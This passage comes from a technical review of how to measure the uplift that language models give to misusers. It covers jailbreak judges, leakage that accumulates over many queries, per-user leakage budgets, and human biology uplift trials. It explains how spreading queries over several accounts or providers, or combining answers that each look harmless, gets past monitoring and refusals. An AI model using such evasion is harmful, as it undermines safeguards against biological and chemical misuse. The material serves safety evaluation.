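| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% | 56 |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% | 26 |

An evaluator who looked only at direct questions would conclude that GPT-5 gave almost no help. Its 1.3% accuracy on them is far below chance because refusals count as wrong answers, and the formula gives an uplift of about −24 points. A real adversary who is refused can still guess, so the additive leakage from the direct question is about zero. To match the theory, an evaluator should let the stand-in use its own answer whenever the strong model refuses.

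Brown and colleagues also ran the control that the earlier experiment needed, in which Qwen2.5 7B answered its own harmless-looking questions. Its accuracy was between 28% and 33%, so most of the rise to 51% with GPT-5 came from GPT-5's replies.

The size of the uplift still depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept questions that strong models could answer and weak ones could not, and only about 4% of the refused questions passed the last filter. The average uplift over everything a safe model refuses would probably be much smaller.

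Another weakness is that the answer key depends on agreement between three models. If all three make the same mistake, a weak model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, which makes the question more likely to pass the last filter. The strong model then gets credit for passing on the error. Review by specialists would show how often this happens. The set also has only 50 questions. If we treat them as a sample from a larger subject, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The reported margins of 2 or 3 points are too narrow to include this sampling error.

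### The same model with a different stand-in

Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with larger openly available models as the adversary. The results for three of them were:

| Stand-in | Accuracy alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift from GPT-5 | Uplift from Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

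GPT-5's uplift on the same questions ranges from zero to 37 percentage points, depending on which of three models stands in for the adversary. Almost all of the variation comes from the stand-ins' scores without help, because they reach similar accuracy with GPT-5's help. Llama 3.1 405B scores low without help partly because it refuses some questions. An adversary could remove those refusals with further training, so part of the uplift measured with Llama is spurious. The baseline should measure the stand-in's knowledge, with refusals removed or counted separately.

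The other differences are real. An adversary who has Qwen3 235B gains nothing from GPT-5 on this test, while one who has only the smallest model gains a good deal. An uplift figure is therefore incomplete without the name of the stand-in. Glukhov and colleagues likewise caution against comparing stand-ins by their scores, because each starts with different abilities and beliefs about the questions.

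It is less clear which stand-in best resembles a person. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak, unrestricted model can serve as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a non-expert. Such a model may have more factual knowledge than a non-expert but be worse at detecting replies that make no sense. Only trials with people can show whether the same replies help the model and a non-expert by similar amounts.

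### What multiple-choice questions leave out

The list of options also affects the measured leak. Suppose the test question is which of procedures 3, 5, 6 and 8 works, and the answer is 3. The reply "1 to 4" raises a novice's chance of success from 1/4 to 1. If the options are procedures 1 to 4, the same reply leaves the chance at 1/4. With all eight procedures as options, it raises the chance from 1/8 to 1/4. The test can therefore make a reply look more or less useful than it would be in practice.

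Answer options can also give away the correct answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed the WMDP biology questions that three language models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions. These clues raise the stand-in's score before it asks anything, which leaves less room for uplift.

The older sets have also become too easy. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that four openly available models answered 78% to 86% of WMDP's biology questions correctly and 65% to 77% of its chemistry questions. A stand-in that starts at 86% can gain at most 14 percentage points, however much the tested model knows. WMDP is also a poor test of refusals, because Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions. They also ranked ten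 models by a combined measure of biology ability, and found that this ranking had a correlation of only 0.11 with the ranking on WMDP biology, compared with 0.94 for BSD.

Developers still use WMDP. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, gives results on all 408 chemistry questions, but warns that higher scores do not directly show a greater capability for chemical misuse. The newer Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on the practical know-how needed in a virology laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes automated tests of this kind as broad and reproducible, but limited in modelling misuse that involves repeated interaction. A language model that takes the adversary's place and asks its own questions supplies some of that interaction, but it can't attempt a procedure, see it fail and then ask a better question.

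The inference game that Fairoze and colleagues introduced in 2026 fits the theory more closely. The adversary has to decide whether a statement about a hidden part of the model's instructions is true, and can first question a public copy of the model to learn how its replies depend on whether such a statement is true. But this secret, like the planted numbers, is not a fact about a hazardous subject.

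### Judges that grade only the reply

Most research on jailbreaks still uses a judge instead of a stand-in. Newer judges improve on checking for a refusal by grading how specific, complete or accurate a reply is. *JailMeter* (2026), for example, extracts the parts of a reply that bear on the harmful question and checks whether they answer it sufficiently. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) compares the reply with a reference answer, so a fluent but wrong reply doesn't count as a success.

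These grades can still depend heavily on which prompt the judge is given with the reply. The review *SoK* (2025) gave a standard judge the same replies from one attack twice, first with the disguised prompt and then with the original harmful question. The judge's verdicts differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

Even a perfectly consistent judge would lack the adversary's prior. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges, which each score a harmful question together with a reply. None accounts for what the person asking already knew, so the reply "1 to 4" would get the same grade for the novice as for the reader with two candidates.

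An answer can therefore get a high grade even if the same help is freely available elsewhere. Brown and colleagues applied StrongREJECT, a graded judge, to models' replies to chemical, biological and cybercrime requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. After a simple jailbreak, most of the models, including weak ones, scored above 80%. On this scale, an adversary who already has one of those weak models could gain at most 20 points from a strong one.

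An evaluator can keep the detailed grading and add the missing baseline by having the judge grade two answers to the harmful question. The stand-in writes the first by itself and the second after questioning the tested model. The judge grades both without knowing which is which, and the evaluator subtracts the first answer's grade from the second's. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for plans written by people. If the grade is proportional to the adversary's expected gain, the difference is additive g-leakage for that stand-in. Judges' grades are rarely proportional to expected gain. For example, a plan with nine of ten steps right may get a grade of 90% and still be sure to fail.

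## Adding up leakage over many answers and setting a limit

An adversary can keep asking questions, in one day or over several months. Many low-scoring answers can add up to a high total, so a limit on the score of each answer may prevent very little.

### Answers that look harmless one at a time

Suppose a model gives the novice three correct answers about the eight procedures: whether the working procedure is among 1 to 4, whether its number is odd, and whether it is among 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each answer halves the number of remaining candidates, regardless of the order in which the model gives them.

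| Answers the novice has seen | Expected gain if failure costs nothing | Expected gain if failure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0 |
| One | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a monitor scores each answer as if the novice had seen no others. If there is no penalty for failure, each answer has an additive leakage of 1/8. The three scores add up to 3/8, but the true total is 7/8. If the penalty is 1, every score is 0 and the true total is 1. Min-entropy leakage adds up correctly here, to three bits.

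Even the min-entropy leakage of separate answers doesn't always add up to their combined leakage. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) describes a system that prints two bits. The first is random, and the second matches it if the secret is 0 and differs if the secret is 1. The earlier reply of two symbols, which match or differ depending on which half of the eight procedures contains the right one, works the same way. If the model gives the two symbols in separate answers, either alone leaves the novice's chance of picking the right procedure at 1/8, but both together raise it to 1/4.

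Two answers that each leak nothing therefore leak one bit together. A better score for single answers would not reveal this leak, because neither answer is informative on its own.

### When leakages add up

Kawamoto and colleagues show what the leakage of each answer implies about the leakage of a combination of answers. Their results apply to leakage measured as a ratio, with gains between 0 and 1, so they don't cover penalties for failure.

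The simplest case is two answers about unrelated secrets. Their leakages in bits add exactly if the adversary's beliefs about the secrets are independent, the answers are independent, and the joint gain is the product of the separate gains. In the task that requires two facts, suppose each fact has four equally likely values. If each answer halves the candidates for a different fact, the chance of getting both right rises from 1/16 to 1/4, which is a leakage of two bits, one from each answer.

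Answers about the same secret can overlap or reinforce each other. If two answers are independent given the secret, their joint min-capacity is at most the sum of their individual min-capacities. The shared random bit makes the answers dependent even given the secret, because anyone who knows the secret can work out either printed bit from the other.

The rule for capacities doesn't apply to every adversary. Suppose an adversary is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and a model answers correctly 90% of the time. A reply of "no" leaves the adversary undecided, so a single reply never improves the best guess, and its leakage is zero. But two independent replies of "no" make the adversary 90% sure of "no". Getting two replies therefore raises the overall chance of a correct guess from 0.9 to 0.972, a leakage of 0.11 bits.

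With the same model, the opposite happens for an adversary who starts undecided. One reply raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second does not raise it further, because it either confirms the first or cancels it.

Kawamoto and colleagues give an upper bound for a particular prior, but it includes a correction that can be large. In the example with the 90% prior, the bound is 3.17 bits, while the true leakage is 0.11 bits. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) also notes that a composition rule for the worst-case secret or prior doesn't imply one for an arbitrary secret or prior.

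The analyst can allow for dependence between answers by scoring each one given the earlier ones. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves that if one answer has a maximal leakage of at most k₁ bits, and the next has at most k₂ bits whatever the earlier answer was, the pair leaks at most k₁ + k₂ bits, even when the later answer depends on the earlier one. In the example of the shared random bit, the first answer scores 0 bits and the second scores 1 bit for a reader who already has the first, which gives the correct total of 1 bit.

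Saeidian and colleagues prove a corresponding upper bound for answers the system has actually given, which a running total requires. The bound holds because each answer multiplies a secret's probability by some factor, so two answers together can't multiply it by more than the product of their largest factors.

A running total of this kind can only rise, even when the adversary ends up knowing no more than at the start. Suppose a model names the correct half of the eight procedures 90% of the time, with independent errors. It first replies "1 to 4", which raises the probability of each of those procedures by a factor of 1.8. It then replies "5 to 8", which raises each of those from 0.025 to 0.125, a factor of 5. The running total is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, but all eight procedures are back at their original probability of 0.125.

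### Repeated and adaptive questions

Asking the same question repeatedly also makes a sum of scores misleading. Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, study replies that are independent given the secret and follow the same probabilities each time. The sum grows without limit, while the true leakage approaches a ceiling exponentially fast. If a model names the correct half of the eight procedures 60% of the time, the figures for a uniform prior are:

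| Number of replies | Sum of the separate leakages | True leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 10 | 2.63 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 100 | 26.3 bits | 0.97 bits |

Replies about the halves can leak at most one bit in total, because they don't help distinguish between procedures within the same half. Reaching that limit requires the errors in different replies to be independent. A model that has learned something false may repeat it in every reply, and then further questions add no information.

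An adversary can also choose each question after reading the previous reply, which sometimes reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose the adversary can either ask which of four pairs contains the working procedure, or ask about a particular pair and learn which of its members works, if either does. An adaptive adversary finds the pair and then asks about it, identifying the procedure in two questions. A fixed list that always identifies the procedure needs four questions, one about each pair. Adapting doesn't help in the first example, where the three questions work equally well as a fixed list.

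Boreale and Pampaloni prove that a long enough fixed list of questions can leak as much information as choosing each question based on earlier answers. The fixed list may need to be longer, but by a factor no greater than the number of different questions available. They conclude that testing fixed lists may be enough for a system such as a database with a manageable number of permitted queries. A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of questions, so this factor puts no useful limit on the list's length. Their proof also assumes that the system has no memory of earlier questions, which is false within a conversation.

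Mestel does allow memory, in deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states, where the secret is another user's continuing activity. The maximum leakage grows either in proportion to the length of the interaction or only with its logarithm, and an efficient algorithm can determine which. A language model is far too large for this algorithm. An evaluator could instead plot the leakage against the number of questions, but a flat curve may still rise later. For the novice with the failure penalty, the curve stays at zero for two answers and then jumps to its maximum.

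### A limit on expected harmful leakage

Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit, which they call information censorship, that covers several questions together. The developer specifies a harmful question, the answers to it that would be harmful to reveal, a set of possible priors and a number of questions k. The safeguards meet the limit ε if the expected IIL is at most ε for every prior in the set and every choice of k questions.

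Checking every combination of k questions is impractical, so the researchers offer a theorem for building the total from single replies. If safeguards hold each reply to ε, they state that

expected IIL of k replies ≤ kε + the sum over j from 2 to k of Dⱼ

Here Dⱼ is the information that reply j gives about the earlier replies when the reader already knows the true answer to the harmful question. If the replies are independent given that answer, or are determined by it, every Dⱼ is zero and the bound is kε.

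The shared random bit shows why the theorem needs the dependence term. If all eight possible answers count as harmful, expected IIL equals Shannon leakage. Each bit leaks nothing on its own, so ε is 0. But someone who knows which half is correct can predict the second bit from the first, so D₂ is one bit. The bound is therefore one bit, which is exactly what the pair leaks.

But the theorem doesn't hold in general. The last step of the proof sums over all possible answers, although expected IIL counts only the harmful ones. Suppose an adversary gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.9. If that answer is correct, the model replies 0 or 1 with equal probability, and otherwise it always replies 1. One reply has an expected IIL of 0.0065 bits. Two independent replies have an expected IIL of 0.0174 bits, which exceeds the bound of 0.0130 even though the dependence term is zero. A developer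 can restore the guarantee by counting every answer as harmful, but the limit then also restricts replies that would lead an adversary to a harmless answer.

The limit also depends on the harmful questions and priors that the developer specifies. It doesn't cover a harmful question that nobody listed, including one that becomes harmful only after a later discovery. The set of priors is even harder to specify. Someone who obtained the first of the two shared bits elsewhere still assigns each procedure a probability of 1/8, as the novice does, but can learn from the second bit which half of the procedures contains the correct one. A list of priors over the procedures can't distinguish these two readers, so the developer would also have to describe any other information that readers might combine with the model's replies.

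The theorem also does not cover an adversary who adapts later questions to earlier answers. It assumes that the questions are fixed in advance and that each is asked in a separate conversation. In the researchers' own experiment, however, the stand-in for the adversary asked up to three questions, read the replies and then asked up to three more.

### What the limit costs other users

The researchers describe a mechanism that would meet a limit ε on the leakage from a single reply. It returns the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns a fixed safe text, such as a refusal. Setting t to ε divided by the largest possible leakage of one reply brings the expected leakage down to ε. The developer has to know that largest leakage over all prompts and priors, which nobody can calculate for a free-text model.

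Suppose the largest leakage is one bit and the developer allows 0.1 bits. The model then answers one time in ten. An adversary who asks the same question ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. To keep the total for ten questions within 0.1 bits, the developer could set t to 0.01, but an honest user who asks once would get an answer one time in a hundred.

A second theorem limits how useful any mechanism of this kind can be. The information that a benign user gains about their own question is at most the sum of three amounts:

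- the permitted leakage ε
- the uncertainty that would remain about the benign question if one knew the answer to the harmful one
- the information that the reply gives an adversary about the harmless answers.

The sum has to be calculated for every listed harmful question and every prior, and the smallest result is the bound.

In the earlier example, an industry uses one of two materials, and each material points to one half of the procedures with probability 0.9. An engineer wants to know which material it uses, which is one bit of information. Knowing the working procedure would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the material. If all eight procedures count as harmful answers and ε is 0, the engineer can therefore learn at most 0.47 bits. To allow a complete answer, the developer must permit at least 0.53 bits of leakage about the procedures.

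The bound doesn't restrict a benign question that is unrelated to every harmful one, but adding harmful questions to the list can lower the bound and never raise it. The bound is an upper limit, and no theorem guarantees that a real mechanism could give the engineer 0.47 bits.

Stadler and colleagues found a related trade-off for least-privilege learning, in which someone shares a processed version of their data that is supposed to support one task and reveal nothing else. They don't count what the task's result reveals, since nobody can use the service without revealing that. They prove that if the shared version carries more than γ bits about the result, it must leak more than γ bits about some other attribute, beyond what the result reveals.

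This trade-off applies to every useful representation because any attribute counts as sensitive. The theorem doesn't identify the attribute, which may be harmless, so it doesn't prove that a useful language model must help with harm. It also assumes that every possible result has some chance of being correct for every input, as when people disagree about the expression on a face. If the input determines the result, a system can share the result alone. Similarly, a model could tell the engineer only the name of the material, which would leak nothing else but would still help the novice choose a procedure.

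In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) apply least privilege inside a language model. They observe that providers usually serve all users through one interface with the same capabilities, and propose restricting which internal computations a request can reach. A provider could use this to give users different levels of access, but it would still have to measure how much each level leaks.

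### How many questions an adversary needs

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, approach accumulation from the other direction. They ask how many queries an adversary needs to determine some target with an error of at most ε, if each reply carries at most I bits of Shannon information about it. Their main result is

number of queries ≥ log₂(1/ε)/I

With an error of 1% and 0.1 bits per reply, this gives at least 67 queries. But the formula fails for replies without noise. Three one-bit answers identify the working procedure with certainty, while the formula requires at least seven for an error of 1%. The same paper gives a version for K equally likely possibilities that avoids this problem:

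number of queries ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I

For the eight procedures, this requires at least two one-bit answers, consistent with the three the novice needs. When K is large enough, as with a long hidden text, this version also implies the simpler formula.

Smith's objection to Shannon's measure applies here too, because the bound is much weaker for an adversary who will accept a modest chance of success. In the ten-step task, where naming the right plan takes 20 bits, an adversary who gets 0.1 bits per reply needs at least 188 queries for a 99% chance of success, but the bound falls to ten queries for a 10% chance and to zero for a 5% chance.

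Kaneko and Baldwin tested the predicted relationship on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 4. The adversary tried to extract hidden instructions, get past a refusal, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. The researchers varied what the adversary could see besides the answer, namely the probabilities of its tokens, the model's written reasoning, or both. They used a trained neural network to estimate the information in each reply and stopped after 2,000 queries.

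An adversary who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Showing token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. When the adversary adapted its prompts to earlier replies, doubling the information per reply roughly halved the number of queries. This pattern did not appear when the adversary didn't adapt its prompts.

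These figures don't measure how many questions it takes to learn something harmful. For the refusal goal, the target is whether an automatic classifier flags the reply, so the figure has the same faults as an attack success rate. The other two goals involve recovering a hidden text, but that text may not be useful for harm.

The definitions may also explain part of the inverse relationship. If success is rare, a reply can carry only a little information about whether the attack succeeded, and the adversary will also need many attempts. For example, when one attempt in a thousand succeeds, even a complete description of the outcome carries only about 0.011 bits. Developers who want to set a query limit should also note that the researchers' method estimates a lower bound on the information in each reply. If the estimate is too low, the attack seems to need more queries than it does, and a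 limit that is too generous looks safe.

### Keeping a leakage budget for each user

A provider could keep a running total of the leakage to each user and refuse further help on hazardous subjects once the total reaches a limit. For ordinary text, counting possible replies gives far too loose an upper bound on leakage, so the provider would have to estimate the leakage instead.

The most practical way to measure total leakage is probably to have a stand-in adversary read the user's whole history and answer a short list of hazardous questions after each new reply. The provider can then compare the stand-in's current beliefs with its initial ones instead of adding up separate scores. This comparison would capture the three successive halvings. It would also capture the shared random bit if both parts were in the history and the stand-in could combine them. Brown and colleagues designed their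 question set to test monitors that track users in this way. The result would still be an estimate, and it could be too low if a person draws better inferences than the stand-in.

The limit should apply to how far the stand-in has narrowed the possibilities. If failure carries a penalty, the expected gain can stay at zero until the last answer. Refusals can also leak information, so the monitor shouldn't step in only when the stand-in approaches the correct answer.

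A simpler way to get around the budget is to open several accounts. A novice with three accounts can get one of the three halving answers from each, and no account goes above one bit. If the provider expects that one person could open 100 accounts and wants to limit that person to one bit in total, it can allow each account only 0.01 bits. Honest users would then get almost no help on the subject. Identity checks would reduce this problem, but people can also share what they learn with each other.

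Choosing how often the budget resets is similarly difficult. Adversaries can keep notes, so if a one-bit budget resets every month, they can get all three answers within three months. But if it never resets, a chemistry student who asks many legitimate questions will eventually use it up.

A provider can't see what users get from other models, books or colleagues. If two providers each supply one of the two shared bits, both will correctly record a leakage of zero. They could detect the combination by pooling their records, but competing companies would then have to share their customers' conversations. Even with pooled records, a reader who has used published sources to narrow the list to procedures 1 and 5 needs only one more bit. A budget small enough to stop this reader would also prevent everyone else from getting a useful answer about which half of the list contains the correct procedure.

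Such a budget could therefore help a provider notice or slow down someone who uses a single account, but it couldn't guarantee a limit on what that person learns. A guarantee is more realistic for a narrow service that gives only yes-or-no replies to users whose identity the provider has checked. For someone who starts with no knowledge and has no other source, ten such replies can raise the chance of success at the ten-step task from about one in a million to at most about one in a thousand.

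Before a release, an evaluator can directly measure how leakage adds up by letting stand-ins ask 1, 10 and 100 questions and reporting the total gain each time. Some stand-ins should start with part of the solution, to represent people who have learned it elsewhere.

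## Comparing the measures with human trials and developers' risk thresholds

Researchers run randomised trials because a test with a stand-in adversary can't show how much a model would help a person. They randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' results.

### How a trial estimates g-leakage

In a trial, the scoring rule is the gain function. The control group's average score can stand in for g-vulnerability before the adversary sees any output, and the average score of the group with the model can stand in for it afterwards.

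Participants start with different knowledge, so a trial averages over many priors. The difference between the average success rates is still the average of the individual differences, but averaging can distort the ratio. In the eight-procedure example, an answer that names the right half raises a novice's chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4 and an expert's from 1/2 to 4/7. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the success rate would rise by a factor of 1.31, even though the novices' chances doubled.

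The formula for g-vulnerability assumes that the adversary always takes the best action, but participants in human trials ask poor questions, reject correct answers and run out of time. The difference between the trial groups may therefore be larger or smaller than the leakage calculated from the formula.

Participants with access to a model also choose their own questions and see hundreds of replies rather than a single output, so a trial can't show which reply helped. But it does capture any skill they gain while working with the model, which the formula leaves out.

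### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks without being taught how: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three of the cell, DNA and virus tasks.

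| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | −0.34 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) | 0.32 |
| A typical task, from a pooled analysis | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | 0.51 |

The negative figure in the first row means little, because it compares four successes with five. Its interval runs from −2.06 to 1.39 bits. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. That ratio of 2.15, or 1.10 bits, lies inside the interval, so the trial can't rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect.

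The difference in completion rates is more informative. A standard approximation gives it a 95% interval from about 10 percentage points lower with models to 7 points higher. The researchers had assumed a rise of 21.6 points, which is well outside this range. So few people finished in either group that even doubling the completion rate would have added only about seven points. An increase of that size would still matter a great deal if each success could cause a catastrophe.

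The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. On 21 of the 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate. The probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The trial therefore found no benefit under a gain function that rewards only the finished sequence, but a probable benefit under one that rewards each step. The first gain function suits an adversary who has eight weeks and no use for unfinished work, while the second is a better guide to one who can continue for longer or find someone else to do the last step.

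### Wrong advice and missing skill

Before this trial, language models had done well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The weak result in the laboratory may be due to the participants' lack of practical skill or to bad advice from the models.

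Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the second problem in the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, pick a method of joining them and carry it out. According to the original records, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

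The choice of pieces and method is the part of the task that corresponds to a secret, and the rest is skill. We can separate the two:

12/77 = 29/77 × 12/29, or 16% = 38% × 41%

If all 77 had known the right plan and carried it out as well as those 29 did, about 32 would have succeeded instead of 12. Perfect information about the plan would therefore have raised the success rate by up to 26 percentage points. The real figure is probably lower, since the people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work.

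Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written prompts. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift. But their evidence is about the quality of the advice, and only a new trial could show how much more often novices would succeed with it.

### A trial with questions and computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, used eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, each working either only with models or only without them. The paper's main reported result is that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval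 2.63 to 6.87). A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes the result the same way.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5, so the multiplicative leakage is about 1.8 bits. Taking the logarithm of 4.16 would overstate it at 2.06 bits, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. At 5%, the odds are 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to a probability of 18%, consistent with their estimate. With the starting accuracy fixed at 5%, the interval for the leakage is 1.3 to 2.4 bits.

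The error is small here because the starting accuracy is low. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, a leakage of only 0.7 bits. An evaluator who converts a published ratio into leakage therefore has to check whether it compares odds or probabilities.

The results also varied between tests:

| Test | Internet only | With models | Difference | Leakage in bits |
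|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.226 | 2.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.309 | 2.0 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | 0.611 | 2.2 |
| A long virology task | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 | −0.1 |

The virology test has the largest ratio, and the coding task has by far the largest difference. In the last row, the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models didn't help there because both groups received the published article the task was based on. If so, the baseline already included most of the information a model could have provided.

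### When the model does better alone

Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. A novice could have copied the model's answers, so the best available strategy on the molecular biology test would have scored at least 0.492, nearly twice the novices' score.

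Copying the models' answers was difficult because participants had several models, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared the answers. On another test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, so the novices' own work sometimes added something. The novices' scores are the better guide for a decision about present risk. The models' own scores indicate what novices might achieve once they learn to use the models well.

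The participants' confidence matters for an adversary who loses something by failing. About 45% of the answers that people with models gave with 100% confidence were correct, compared with about 35% for people without models. If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 1, acting on such an answer has an expected gain of −0.10 with models and −0.30 without, so both groups would do better to abstain. But people with models reported very high confidence more often, so models could lead more of these adversaries to make attempts. Those attempts would have a negative expected gain for the adversaries but would raise the expected damage to other people.

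### Reconciling the two trials

Both trials used models from around mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the contrast between the trials as a sign that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants, time limits and scoring.

Both results can be right. Suppose a model raises the chance that a novice finds the right plan from 5% to 17%, as in the second trial, and that a novice with the right plan carries it out 41% of the time, as in the DNA task. The chance of success then rises from about 2% to 7%. The ratio is the same as for finding the plan, but the difference shrinks from 12 percentage points to 5, which lies within the interval from the laboratory trial.

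Trials with newer models have also covered planning. For the 2026 system card, or safety report, of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested biologists with PhDs. They scored an average of 0.64 with models and 0.37 with the internet alone, a leakage of 0.8 bits. None of their plans was fully viable, so under a gain function that rewards only fully viable plans, both scores and the leakage would be zero.

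Even a large effect in a trial might correspond to a smaller change in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. In bits, the uplift would be 2.3 and the rise in risk would be 1. One possible reason for the difference is that novices are only one source of such outbreaks.

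### How developers define a dangerous amount of help

Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the High thresholds from the April 2025 version. The one for biology and chemistry refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. An earlier threshold from Anthropic refers to the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. The definitions specify different parts of the measurement:

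| Threshold | Adversary | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Not stated | "Existing bottlenecks" | Large-scale cyber operations, or automated discovery and use of important vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, earlier weapons threshold | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Making or obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deploying them |

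OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry is the closest to a formal measurement because it states all three. Its fixed baseline also prevents a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. The control groups in the two trials are close to this baseline because they had the internet without language models. But "meaningful" doesn't specify a ratio or a difference, or how large either must be.

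Anthropic has since revised its approach. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, has a section on risk reports and their external review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0 commits the company to a minimum level of protection at its chemical and biological thresholds, including classifiers and access controls. Version 3.0 also recommends that developers at certain thresholds provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, though Anthropic doesn't commit itself unconditionally to doing so. This recommendation is closer to additive leakage than a capability threshold is, because it concerns the increase in the probability of harm.

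None of the threshold definitions quoted here uses min-entropy leakage or g-leakage, though the frameworks and system cards may use them elsewhere.

A developer could write a threshold in these terms, for example that eight weeks of access must not raise a science graduate's chance of completing a specified task by more than two percentage points over web search. This would make clear what to measure, but measuring it would be expensive. With success rates near 6%, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to estimate the difference to within two points, whereas the laboratory trial had fewer than 80.

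Developers also have to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Ruling this out requires an upper bound on the help a model could give, and most tests give only a lower bound. A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold therefore takes the uncertainty into account, but it may also restrict models that are below the threshold.

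### Ratios in cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm itself. For each of nine types of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To calculate the probability of success, it divides each attack into necessary steps and multiplies the steps' probabilities. Experts then estimate how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular security problems.

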